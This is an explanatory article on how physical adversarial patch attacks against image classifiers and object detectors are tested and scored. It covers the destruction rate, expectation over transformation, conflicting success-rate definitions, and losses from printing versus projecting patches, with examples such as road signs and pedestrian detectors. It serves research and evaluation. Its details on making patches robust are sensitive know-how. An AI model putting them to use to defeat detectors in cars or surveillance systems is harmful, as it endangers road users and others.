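# Measuring the success of physical adversarial attacks, and the gap between digital and physical tests

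## What a physical attack test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In computer vision, the attacker looks for a change δ to an image x that makes the model's output for x + δ differ from its output for x, while keeping the size of δ under some limit, often one so low that a person would not notice the change. Early research assumed that the attacker could alter the pixels of an image file and feed the file directly to the model. In a physical attack, the attacker does not have that access and instead changes an object or a scene, and the model receives a camera's image of it.

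Physical attacks usually use an adversarial patch, an image region optimised to cause a model error, which the attacker prints and sticks onto an object or lays beside it. The targets are mostly classifiers, which assign one label to an image, or detectors, which find objects in an image and give each a box, a label and a confidence score. Unlike a detector, a classifier needs a person or another program to crop the object out of the image first.

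In the best-known case, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier trained on US road signs would label it Speed Limit 45. The classifier did so in every photograph from fifteen fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone video taken from a moving car. These results are attack success rates, the share of trials that count as successes.

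The test measured how often the stickers fooled a classifier, not how a car would respond to the sign. Whether road-sign attacks also fool detectors was already in dispute. The researchers also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they later cropped at random, with most of the sign still in view, the average success rate fell to 70%. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which part of the process, from camera image to the car's response, was tested.

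### From image file to system response

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: the attacker crafts the pattern on a computer, the attacker manufactures it, a sensor captures it, and the attack takes effect. Testing requires a finer division, because the patch can lose some of its effect at each of nine points: file, printer, surface, light, lens and sensor, image processing, model, tracking and action.

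In the file, the patch is a grid of exact colour values, and the optimiser may have exploited very small differences between neighbouring pixels. Saving the file as a JPEG discards some of these differences. The printer then cannot reproduce every colour, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) found that colour accuracy also varied from one 3D print to the next. Printing also gives the patch a physical size. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on traffic-sign attacks, tested signs printed on A4 paper, far smaller than real ones, and suggests that the loss of image quality with distance may have weakened the attack.

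The surface a patch is on can also distort it. During optimisation the patch usually lies flat on a flat picture, but a shirt creases, and a patch on the side of an object turns away as the camera moves past. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) count this mismatch among the main limits of patches, and also list shadow, changing brightness and partial covering of the object as sources of distortion. Light also changes the colours, which printing has already altered.

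Distance and the lens determine how many pixels the patch occupies in the captured image. Blur and sensor noise alter those pixels. A very faint pattern may not register at all, so Wei and colleagues expect physical attacks to need much stronger patterns than digital ones. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), a demonstration against face-recognition cameras, adds autofocus and proprietary preprocessing to these factors. The camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor data into a finished picture, which other software usually crops and resizes before the model receives it.

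Success depends heavily on which model the attacker had. In a white-box attack, the attacker optimises the patch on the victim model, with full access to its structure and weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch on a different model and then tries it on the victim. Transfer often lowers the success rate even in digital tests. The experiments in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) suggest that physical testing adds to this loss, because patches that had transferred well to some models digitally did worse after printing and capture.

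A test on single images ends with the detections, but a vehicle passes them to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame and can keep track of an object through short gaps. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) describe a case where tracking decided the outcome. With one published attack on a stop sign, a detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker was already tracking the sign by the time the car had to start braking. The planner and the controller, which turn tracked objects into braking and steering, therefore had the information they needed to stop the car, and the frames that the patch spoiled closer to the sign came too late to prevent this.

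### The destruction rate

Attempts to measure these losses go back to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They changed every pixel of a photograph by at most ε, rather than adding a patch, with ε no larger than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They chose the changes in three ways. The "fast" method takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the model's error. The basic iterative method takes many steps of size 1. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

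The researchers printed clean and altered images side by side on an office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet. They photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Software used the QR codes to straighten each photo and crop out the images. The researchers then ran the cropped images through Inception v3, the classifier they had designed the altered images to fool. This was a white-box test of how the printer, light and camera affected the attack on flat paper.

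They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of working digital examples that fail after being printed and photographed. Let n be the number of images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, with both versions tested as files. Let m be the number of these images whose altered version the model labels correctly once it has been printed and photographed. The destruction rate is m / n. Each cell below gives the rate for randomly chosen images, then for images on which the digital attack had already worked with high confidence. Each experiment used 102 images.

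| Method | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.5% / 5.1% | 33.3% / 14.6% | 46.7% / 32.4% | 61.1% / 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% / 60.0% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% |
| Least likely class | 72.2% / 87.5% | 86.3% / 88.9% | 90.3% / 91.9% | 82.1% / 93.1% |

The ranking of the methods reversed when the images were photographed. On randomly chosen files with ε = 16, the classifier got 1.0% of the altered images right under the least-likely-class method and 36.3% under the fast method. On the photographs, it got 60.0% right under the least-likely-class method and 36.4% under the fast method. Selecting images on which the digital attack had fooled the classifier with high confidence did not help the iterative methods, and mostly hurt them. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the way these methods reach high confidence, through fine adjustments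 between pixels that are lost when the image is photographed.

A follow-up test on 1,000 images supports this. It applied one distortion at a time, in software, to adversarial examples made with ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the examples from the iterative methods. Loss of detail seems to have damaged these faint, full-image perturbations much more than changes in light did.

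The destruction rate has two weaknesses. It doesn't account for the effect of photography on clean images. In the experiment with the fast method at ε = 16, accuracy on clean images fell from 85.3% to 79.8% between file and photo, and a photo too poor for the classifier to label at all would count as a surviving attack. The rate also counts only the attacks that stop working after capture, not those that start working. In the same experiment, the classifier's accuracy on altered images hardly changed even though the camera had destroyed one working example in eight, so roughly as many images must have started to fool the classifier only after capture.

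These values are dated because they come from a single 2016 classifier and from attacks that were not adapted for a camera. Kurakin and colleagues treated their results as a lower bound on what a better-prepared attacker could achieve.

### Preparing a patch for the camera

Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which became the standard way to prepare a physical attack. Each step of the optimisation draws random transformations t from a chosen distribution T. These may rotate, shrink, shift or brighten the image, or add noise. The step then adjusts the pattern x′ to raise the average of log P(target label | t(x′)) over these draws, minus a penalty for visible change. A pattern that works only at one exact angle scores badly on that average, so the optimisation moves towards coarser patterns that work at many angles. For solid objects, t can be a full rendering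 of the object in a random pose.

The non-printability score measures how far a pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, Eykholt and colleagues multiply together its distances to every colour in a printable set, then add up the results. A colour that exactly matches a printable one contributes zero. The optimiser treats the sum as a penalty, which pushes the pattern towards printable colours.

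Both make a patch more robust, but neither measures whether it works. T is a list of distortions that somebody chose, so a high average over T means only that the optimisation succeeded on T. Athalye and colleagues say that nobody can capture the true distribution without modelling all the physics, so they optimise over a proxy and then test the results with photographs. In simulation, the classifier gave their 200 textured 3D objects the attacker's label in 83.4% of random poses on average. They then printed two objects and took 100 photos of each. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photos and a baseball "espresso" in 59%. Two objects are too few to estimate a general loss, but the baseball shows that robustness in simulation does not guarantee physical robustness. Eykholt and colleagues thought that synthetic transformations would miss subtle physical effects, so they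 mixed real photographs of signs into their optimisation. That probably makes the proxy better, but it is still part of making the patch. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) likewise treats EOT and the non-printability score as improvements to how attackers generate patches, which still have to be evaluated.

### Four kinds of test

Tests start and end at different points in the chain. A digital test pastes the patch into an image file and reads the model's output, skipping every step from printing to the camera's processing. It is inexpensive and allows an exact comparison, because the same picture can be tested with and without the patch. Its typical error is geometric. Yuan and Zhang point out that a pasted patch can keep its front-facing appearance where a real one would be slanted, partly hidden or too small. When they compared pasted patches with matched photographs in seven real scenes,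 the digital test could predict high success in close, oblique views where the printed patch almost never worked.

A simulated test places the patch in a three-dimensional scene and renders it. This accounts for geometry and light as far as the renderer models them, and the tester can vary camera position and weather at will. The test still doesn't use a real print or a real camera, and the scene may not correspond to any real place.

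In a physical test on a model, somebody prints the patch, films it, and then feeds the images to the model. This covers the steps from printer to model but leaves out tracking and action. Comparing the results with those of digital tests gives the digital-to-physical gap, the difference between an attack's success in the two settings. The gap need not be the same for every attack. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a detector that finds cars from above. In digital tests, patches on the ground around the car did best, cutting the detector's score for the presence of an object by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. The roof patch did better in two sets of outdoor recordings of parked cars in sunlight, where it lowered the score to 25% and 29% of its normal level, while the ground patches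 lowered it only to 43% and 75%.

The two measures differ slightly because Woo and Lee could not photograph an identical outdoor scene with and without the patch. The light, the camera and the car all shift a little between takes, so they compared averages over separate sets of frames. The reversal is large enough to hold despite this difference. Every physical test has the same difficulty repeating a scene exactly, and each photograph records only one distance, angle and kind of light.

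Only a physical test on a whole system covers every step from the printed patch to the braking car. But if the car stops correctly, the test does not show which stage defeated the patch. Such tests also cover few conditions, because road tests are slow, expensive and dangerous. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore filmed printed signs on a real road, measured how often detectors found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a driving simulator. None of the attacks made the simulated car run the stop sign, although the strongest had a success rate of 71.2% at the detector. Even that figure overstates the attack's effect, because it matches an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest bands the detector never found the clean sign either. By the same average, the detector missed the clean sign about 66% of the time.

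Most published studies test the model but not the full system around it. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks and defences for AI in autonomous driving, found that 90.5% of the works it covered evaluated the individual component, while 16 of 63 included some form of system-level evaluation, including in simulators. For surveillance cameras, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, describe a similar progression from digital tests to laboratory prints, changes of camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. They judge, without giving a count, that most papers stop at the early stages.

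## Defining success on a single image

A test of the model alone needs one rule for which images to include and another for which of those count as successes. Papers differ on both rules but report the result under the same name, attack success rate. The choice of rules can change that rate by tens of percentage points on the same set of photographs.

### Classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues gave a formula for their road-sign tests. The tester photographs the clean sign and the attacked sign from the same distance and angle. Let c be the clean photograph, A(c) the matching photograph of the attacked sign, and f the classifier. Let y be the true label and y* the label the attacker wants. Then:

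ASR = (number of pairs with f(A(c)) = y* and f(c) = y) / (number of pairs with f(c) = y)

A pair of photographs, one of the clean sign and one of the stickered sign from the same distance, counts only if the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly. If it mislabels the clean sign from 40 feet, a wrong label for the stickered sign at 40 feet is not evidence that the stickers caused the error. In the tests on the US road-sign classifier, this condition excluded no pairs, because the classifier labelled every clean sign correctly.

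In harder conditions, it matters a great deal whether the success rate counts only photographs that the classifier reads correctly without the attack. Suppose a classifier reads the clean sign correctly in 60 of 100 photographs. A sticker makes it misread 30 of those 60, and it still misreads the other 40. If any wrong label is a success, the rate is 50% when only the 60 are counted and 70% when all 100 are. A blank sticker with no effect would score 40% on all 100.

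For an attack that aims at one particular label, leaving out the condition can lower the success rate instead. A classifier that fails on a blurred clean photograph will seldom output the attacker's label, so such photographs mostly add to the denominator. If the sticker produced the attacker's label in 30 of the 60 good photographs and 4 of the 40 bad ones, the rate would be 50% with the condition and 34% without it.

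The formula as written measures targeted success. For untargeted success, the tester replaces f(A(c)) = y* with f(A(c)) ≠ y, which counts any wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted rate is always at least as high as the targeted rate. The gap between them is the share of trials in which the classifier outputs a wrong label other than the target. Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it a cash machine, which worked from 10 of 14 positions (71.4%). From the other four, the classifier labeled it a pitcher, so the untargeted rate was 100%. A sticker meant to make the classifier label a microwave as a phone worked from nine of ten positions. From the tenth, the classifier correctly labeled it a microwave, so both rates were 90%.

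The formula also counts the classifier's top label no matter how low its confidence is. In one test, the researchers altered a Right Turn sign so that the classifier would label it Stop. At 5 feet and 30 degrees, this counted as a success even though the confidence was only 0.13. If a label needed a confidence of 0.5 to count, the successes on that sign would drop from 11 in 15 to 1 in 15. For the black and white stickers on the stop sign, they would drop from 15 to 11. A system with such a threshold would still not read the altered signs correctly, but it would probably report no sign instead of the wrong one, which may lead the car to act differently.

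### Detectors

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. It may return no box, a box in the wrong place, or several boxes for one object. Internally, it proposes many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and discards those below a threshold. It then keeps only the highest-scoring box from each cluster of near-duplicates.

The tester decides whether a remaining box matches the object by measuring intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the box shares with the object's true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. By convention, a box with the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive. A box that matches no object is a false positive, and an object with no matching box is a miss.

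A tester can use these counts to report a hiding attack in several ways. The miss rate is the share of all frames in which the detector misses the object. The conditional success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses the patched object, counting only frames in which it found the clean one. The fall in detection is the detection rate without the patch minus the rate with it, in percentage points.

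A tester can also ignore the threshold and measure the fall in confidence. In digital tests, Woo and Lee compute (s − ŝ)/s for each detection, where s is the detector's score for the presence of an object in the clean image and ŝ is its score with the patch, and average the results. This measures how strongly the patch acts, but not whether the detector loses the object. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds an object whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, a 42% reduction, but loses one whose score falls from 0.55 to 0.45, an 18% reduction.

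### One hundred frames

In a hypothetical test, a detector finds a clean object in 80 of 100 frames. With the patch on, it loses the object in 50 of those 80 frames and still misses it in the 20 where it had missed the clean object. The miss rate is 70/100, or 70%. The conditional success rate is 50/80, or 62.5%. The detection rate falls from 80% to 30%, a drop of 50 percentage points. All three figures are correct, and a paper could report any of them as the attack success rate.

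The miss rate makes the attack look most successful because it includes the 20 frames that the detector would have missed anyway. Such frames made up most of the 71.2% success rate in the road-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues. The detector found the clean sign in 34% of frames. If the patch never helped the detector, it lowered that rate by only about 5 percentage points, which is a conditional success rate of about 15%.

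These figures also depend on the confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold in the example was 0.50, and the tester then applies a lower and a higher threshold to the same stored scores. The counts in the other two rows are invented, like the first set, but they follow the usual pattern, in which a higher threshold removes boxes from both sets of frames.

| Confidence threshold | Found clean | Found with patch | Miss rate | Conditional success rate | Fall in detection |
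|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95 | 70 | 30% | 26.3% | 25 points |
| 0.50 | 80 | 30 | 70% | 62.5% | 50 points |
| 0.75 | 50 | 5 | 95% | 90% | 45 points |

Every row uses the same patch and photographs, yet the miss rate more than triples from the lowest threshold to the highest. The fall in detection grows and then shrinks, because at 0.75 the detector finds the clean object in only half the frames, so the patch has fewer detections to remove. Two papers that report conditional success rates of 90% and 26% at different thresholds may have tested equally strong patches. Since the scores already exist, testers can report results at several thresholds without taking new photographs.

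### Average precision

Most digital tests of detectors report a different measure, the fall in mean average precision (mAP). To compute average precision, the tester sorts all the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list. At each box, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In its simplest form, this is the average of the precision values at the points where the detector finds each real object, counting zero for each object it misses. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes.

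Average precision can fall even when the detector misses nobody, so the fall is not an attack success rate. Suppose an image set contains ten people and the detector finds all ten with no false boxes, so average precision is 100%. A patch then causes ten false boxes that all score higher than the ten real people, whom the detector still finds. Precision is now 1/11 at the first real person and 10/20 at the last, and it averages about 33% over the ten, a fall of 67 points.

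Average precision can also stay the same when an attack succeeds completely. If a patch lowers the scores of the true boxes around ten people from 0.9 to 0.3 and causes no false boxes, the order of the boxes ranked by score doesn't change, so average precision computed over the whole list remains at 100%. But a system with a detection threshold of 0.5 would miss all ten people.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that in practice the measure overstates the success of hiding attacks on pedestrian detectors. A patch may break one person's box into several smaller ones, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5, or leave a single box around the upper body that also falls short. In either case the tester records a miss and one or more false positives. Cao and colleagues argue that the attack has not made the person invisible,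 because a car would still slow down or stop for a box around half a pedestrian. This is plausible for braking, but a badly placed box could still cause an error in estimating distance.

Some papers measure success against detectors as 1 − TP/TP′, where TP is the number of true positives with the patch and TP′ is the number of objects in the ground truth. This rate also depends on the IoU cut-off, as well as on where the ground truth comes from. In the 100-frame example, TP is 30. If a person labelled the object in every frame, TP′ is 100 and the formula gives the 70% miss rate. If the detector's own clean detections serve as ground truth, as is common in this literature, TP′ is 80 and the formula gives 62.5%.

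Cao and colleagues propose a stricter rule. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's true box. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden, and the rule excludes images in which the detector found nobody before the patch was added. The rule fits their concern for pedestrians, but its result depends on how crowded the images are. An image with ten people is a full success even if only one of them is hidden. But in a dense crowd, a missed person may not count as hidden because a neighbour's predicted box touches their true box.

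Average precision is also hard to compare between papers because the mAP on clean images varies. Woo and Lee's detector had an mAP of 56.22% on clean images, and their roof patch lowered it to 5.98%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the clean detections as ground truth, which makes the clean mAP 100% by definition, and reports 6.95% for one of its patches. Although the final values are similar, the first patch lowered mAP by about 50 points and the second by about 93.

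The choice between average precision and confidence can reverse a conclusion, even within one study. Woo and Lee tested whether it helps to add simulated rain, fog and other weather while optimising a patch. The roof patch made without weather cut the detector's confidence by 72.59%, while the one made with weather cut it by 53.76%. They conclude that weather is unnecessary. However, the patch made with weather reduced mAP to 4.10%, lower than the 5.98% for the patch made without it, and the same reversal appears for both other placements around the car. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports average precision and attack success rate separately, so readers can see when they disagree.

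### Frames in which the detector finds nothing

Many sign-recognition systems work in two stages, with a detector that finds the sign and a classifier that reads it. A tester then has to decide what to do with frames in which the first stage finds nothing. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, leave them out. They drove towards printed signs at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen, and processed every fifth frame. Their success rate is the number of frames in which the system detected the sign and gave it the attacker's label, divided by the number of frames in which it detected the sign. (The formula they print has "misclassified" on top, which would admit any wrong label, but their text specifies the attacker's label.)

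A missed sign is therefore left out of both the numerator and the denominator. In the earlier example, the detector finds the patched sign in 30 of 100 frames. If the classifier gives the attacker's label in 24 of those and the right label in six, the success rate under this rule is 24/30, or 80%. The attacker's label appears in 24% of all frames. The system fails to read the sign correctly in 94% of all frames, because the 70 misses also count as failures.

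Whether the rule overstates the attack's success depends on the attacker's goal. Sitawarin and colleagues tested altered traffic signs and company logos altered to pass as traffic signs. If the system misses an altered traffic sign, the driver loses a real instruction, and the rule ignores that harm. Missing an altered logo does no harm and means the attack failed, so leaving out that frame raises the success rate. Their system also discards low-confidence readings as false detections, so the denominator probably excludes some frames in which the attack partly worked.

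The rule also makes it impossible to measure the gap between digital and physical success from their results. In the digital test, 54.34% of 440 different altered images of traffic signs got the attacker's label. In the drive-by test the rate was 92.82%, but this was a share of only the frames with a detection, for two signs that the researchers had chosen because they did well in simulation.

This mismatch is common. Cao and colleagues list nine earlier papers on detector attacks. Eight report mAP, and those that also give a success rate use it only for the physical test. Yan and colleagues likewise report mAP for their digital tests and success rates for their physical tests, so one result cannot be subtracted from the other to measure the gap. The physical success rates come from 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle, but the paper does not say what counted as a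 successful trial.

### Definitions compared

In the physical test in *The Outline of Deception*, the researchers applied the clean-image condition first, checking that all four classifiers labelled every clean photograph correctly at the same distances and angles. They then divided the number of successes by the number of attacked photographs. This gives the same result as the formula of Eykholt and colleagues if every clean photograph passes the check. The table also includes *SwitchPatch* (2025), which covers patches meant to act only when a trigger is present. An attack succeeds if the patch has its effect under the trigger and the model behaves normally without it. For models that estimate distance, the effect counts only if the error is at least 14%, or 1.4 metres on an object 10 metres away.

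| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Threshold | One trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Pairs with the attacker's label on the attacked sign and the right label on the clean one | Pairs with the right label on the clean sign | None; top label | A pair of photographs at one distance and angle |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, drive-by | Frames with the attacker's label | Frames with a detected sign | Minimum confidence for a reading | Every fifth video frame |
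| Cao and colleagues, standard rate | Objects with no matching box | Objects in the ground truth | IoU of 0.5, plus the detector's confidence threshold | One object |
| Cao and colleagues, stricter rate | Images with at least one person whom no box touches | Images with at least one person found before the patch | Any overlap defeats the attack | One image |
| *The Outline of Deception*, physical | Photographs with a wrong label | All attacked photographs, after a clean check | None; top label | One cropped photograph |
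| *SwitchPatch* | Cases with the effect under the trigger and normal output without it | Cases tested | Depends on the task; 14% error for distance | One case, with and without the trigger |
| Yan and colleagues, physical | Successful trials, by an unstated rule | 20 trials per distance and angle | Not given for these trials | One "experiment" |
| Woo and Lee, physical | Mean score over frames with the patch | Mean score over frames without it | None | One frame; the result is a ratio, not a success rate |

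Any two rows can give different numbers for the same recordings. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* argues that success rates over video frames, as papers usually report them, do not allow a fair comparison between patches. Much of the problem is missing information that a paper could supply in a few lines.

### The minimum a paper must state

For a hiding attack, four counts are enough to recover every rate in the 100-frame example: frames in which the detector found the object both with and without the patch (30), only without it (50), only with it (0), and in neither case (20). The third count is easy to forget, but a patch sometimes causes the detector to find an object it would otherwise have missed, and a conditional success rate leaves out those frames.

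The four counts require matched pairs of frames, with and without the patch, which are difficult to get outdoors or from a moving car. A tester with two separate recordings of 100 frames each has only the totals, here 80 detections without the patch and 30 with it. Detection still falls by 50 points, but the conditional success rate could be anywhere from 62.5%, if all 30 frames detected with the patch correspond to frames detected without it, to 87.5%, if only 10 do. A paper without matched pairs should therefore report the two detection rates instead of a conditional rate.

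For a classifier, a paper has to report how many clean photographs got the right label, and how many attacked photographs got the right label, the attacker's target label or another wrong label. For a two-stage system, it also has to report how many frames had no detection, with and without the attack. If the attack is meant to make a system report an object that isn't there, the paper must include the number of false alarms at the same spot before the attack.

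Along with the counts, a paper should report the confidence threshold, the IoU cut-off, the source of the ground truth, and whether a trial is a photograph, a frame, an object or a whole run past the sign. If the paper compares digital and physical results, all of these must be the same in both tests.

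## Printed patches compared with digitally pasted ones

In a digital test, researchers paste a patch into a photograph by overwriting pixels. The patch keeps the exact colours of its file, has sharp edges and lies flat. It neither casts nor receives shadows. It also lacks the blur and noise of its surroundings because it did not pass through the camera's lens and sensor.

### What printing changes

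An image file describes colours as mixtures of red, green and blue light, and ink on paper cannot match the most vivid of them. The printer replaces each colour it cannot print with one it can, so two colours that differed in the file may look the same on paper. Ink spreads into plain paper and blurs fine detail. Glossy paper keeps more of the detail but reflects lamps and sunlight, and the glare hides part of the pattern. The person mounting the print can also crease it, tilt it or place it off centre.

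The non-printability score addresses only colour and relies on a list of printable colours. *TRAP* (2026), which covers patches against models that control robots, measures the colour change directly. The researchers printed a board of reference colours, photographed it, and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the colour in the file. During optimisation, they applied this network to the patch's colours before pasting the patch into images. The network captures the combined effect of the printer, camera and lighting, so a change in any of them would probably require a new board.

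The number of colours in a patch may matter less than its fine detail. In digital tests, *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) found that reducing the number of colours left the patch about as strong as the original. Under heavy blur, though, the patch did not change what the detector found.

### A paired test

A gap between pasted and printed results does not show which of these changes caused it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), for instance, could not separate the effects of printer and paper from those of the renderer and the lighting. To find where the patch becomes less effective, a tester can run the same patch against the same victim model in four stages.

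The tester first fixes a blank card to the object, photographs it, and pastes the patch over the card in the photograph. The tester then replaces the card with a screen showing the patch, and next with a print of the same size. Finally, the tester takes the object and the print outdoors. The camera, distance, angle and confidence threshold stay the same throughout. The results in the last column are invented.

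| Stage | What is new | Frames in which the patch hides the object |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted into a photograph | Nothing; this is the baseline | 80 of 100 |
| Shown on a screen and photographed indoors | Lens, sensor, image processing, screen colours | 72 of 100 |
| Printed and photographed indoors | Ink, paper, gloss, mounting | 45 of 100 |
| Printed and photographed outdoors | Sunlight, shadow, wind, background | 40 of 100 |

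The largest loss here, 27 points, is between the screen and the indoor print, so the tester should check the ink and paper first. The difference also reflects the screen itself, which gives off its own light and has its own range of colours.

Each stage also needs photographs of the object without a patch and with a control patch, which is an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place. The tester should digitally paste the patch into an outdoor photograph. If the pasted patch fails there too, the new scene alone is enough to explain the failure, and printing may not have contributed.

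*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* used the screen stage as its physical test, with life-sized cardboard cut-outs in place of people. This setup removed differences between prints, poses and placements. The patches still outperformed earlier designs, as they had in digital tests. With a screen, the researchers could leave out the non-printability score, so their result shows little about how the patches would perform on paper.

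The studies below each ran only part of this sequence.

### Stickers and projected patches

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared pasted patches with printed stickers on five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They used two published attacks, DPatch against the YOLOv3 detector and Robust DPatch against the Faster R-CNN detector. They photographed the objects from half a metre away and printed the stickers on heavy paper with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000.

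| Detector | No patch | Pasted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Mean of both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The pasted patches lowered mean confidence by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, so printing and photographing the patches removed more than three quarters of their effect. The loss varied widely between objects. With YOLOv3, the cup's score fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the pasted patch and to 0.58 with the printed one, so the printed patch had about half the effect of the pasted one. The potted plant's score fell from 0.81 to 0.25 with the pasted patch but rose slightly, to 0.87, with the printed one.

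These patches were weak even when pasted digitally. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted versions would have hidden the object in two of the ten combinations of object and detector, and the printed versions in none. Biton and colleagues ran both attacks with the default settings of a software library and at most 1,000 optimisation steps. As Schack and colleagues point out, DPatch's inventors had tested it only digitally. The results show that a patch not prepared for the camera can lose most of its effect when printed, but a better-prepared patch might lose less.

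To find the cause, Biton and colleagues compared three digital patches with their printed versions through three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, which they attribute to inaccurate colours in printing. But they also photographed an unchanged indoor scene every 30 seconds, and 78.26% of the pixels differed from one shot to the next. These percentages count any difference, even one too small to matter, so the 99.34% figure is a poor measure of how badly the printer reproduced the colours.

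The largest change in any single pixel is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 255, it averaged 221 between digital and printed patches and 75 between repeated shots. Camera noise therefore does not explain the whole difference, though a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could also change one pixel by a very large amount. The camera and the light affected the printed patches too, so the comparison cannot isolate the printer's contribution.

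Biton and colleagues' alternative, PAPLA (Physical-domain Adversarial Patch Learning Augmentation), uses a projector instead of a printer. The system projects the patch onto the object, photographs the result, and adjusts the patch to lower the detector's confidence. This cycle repeats, so every step of the optimisation includes the real surface, light and camera. With DPatch and YOLOv3, through a single lens, the projected patches lowered the stop sign's score to 0, the car's to 0.16, the plant's to 0.26 and the cup's to 0.15. With printed patches, the scores were 1.00, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.65.

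In this comparison, the projected patches differ from the stickers both in how they reach the object and in where they were optimised. A projector also brightens the object and its surroundings, and the comparison does not include a projection of plain light to show how much of the drop comes from brightness alone.

The effect of the projected patches also depended heavily on the set-up. In a test of another attack on six cups, confidence fell by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups but by 45% on the blue one. In 81 runs on the car, a 33 cm model, the median drop was under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Biton and colleagues compared projected patches with stickers on the car at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance, the detector could not find the car even without a patch.

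Viewpoint also seems to have mattered. Taking the higher score from the two lenses of a stereo camera raised the car's score under projection from 0.16 to 0.59. Projection also needs a clear line of sight to a stationary object with a solid surface, which rules out moving cars and bicycles. Outdoors, it lowered a parked car's score from 0.95 to 0, but lowered a stop sign's score only to 0.39.

### Copying the physical change in software

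Another response to the gap is to make the digital test more realistic. Schack and colleagues tried this with a table-top scene of household objects. Their patch, printed on ordinary paper, was meant to suppress detections anywhere in the picture. When they rotated or resized the patch, digital and physical results followed similar patterns, although the digital patch was stronger.

Coloured light was harder to reproduce digitally. The researchers lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to find the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best reproduced the photograph. In the example they highlight, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital copy, so the patch was much more effective in the copy. They describe this as a discrepancy of about 64%, which is the difference between the two values divided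 by the larger one.

That percentage comes from one scene and one colour of light, and the network learned from only 23 photographs. Its copies remained inaccurate, and Schack and colleagues take this as a sign that colour adjustments alone cannot reproduce a coloured lamp. Their explanation is plausible because a lamp lights each surface differently, while their software changes the whole image in the same way. But a better-trained network might have narrowed the gap.

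### Printed patches seen from overhead

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report the most complete physical failure in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had trained further on satellite, aircraft or drone images. In digital tests, the larger of two patches lowered mean average precision from 0.45 to 0.00 on the aircraft images and from 0.71 to 0.02 on the drone images. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 0.27 on the aircraft images but did not lower it on the drone images.

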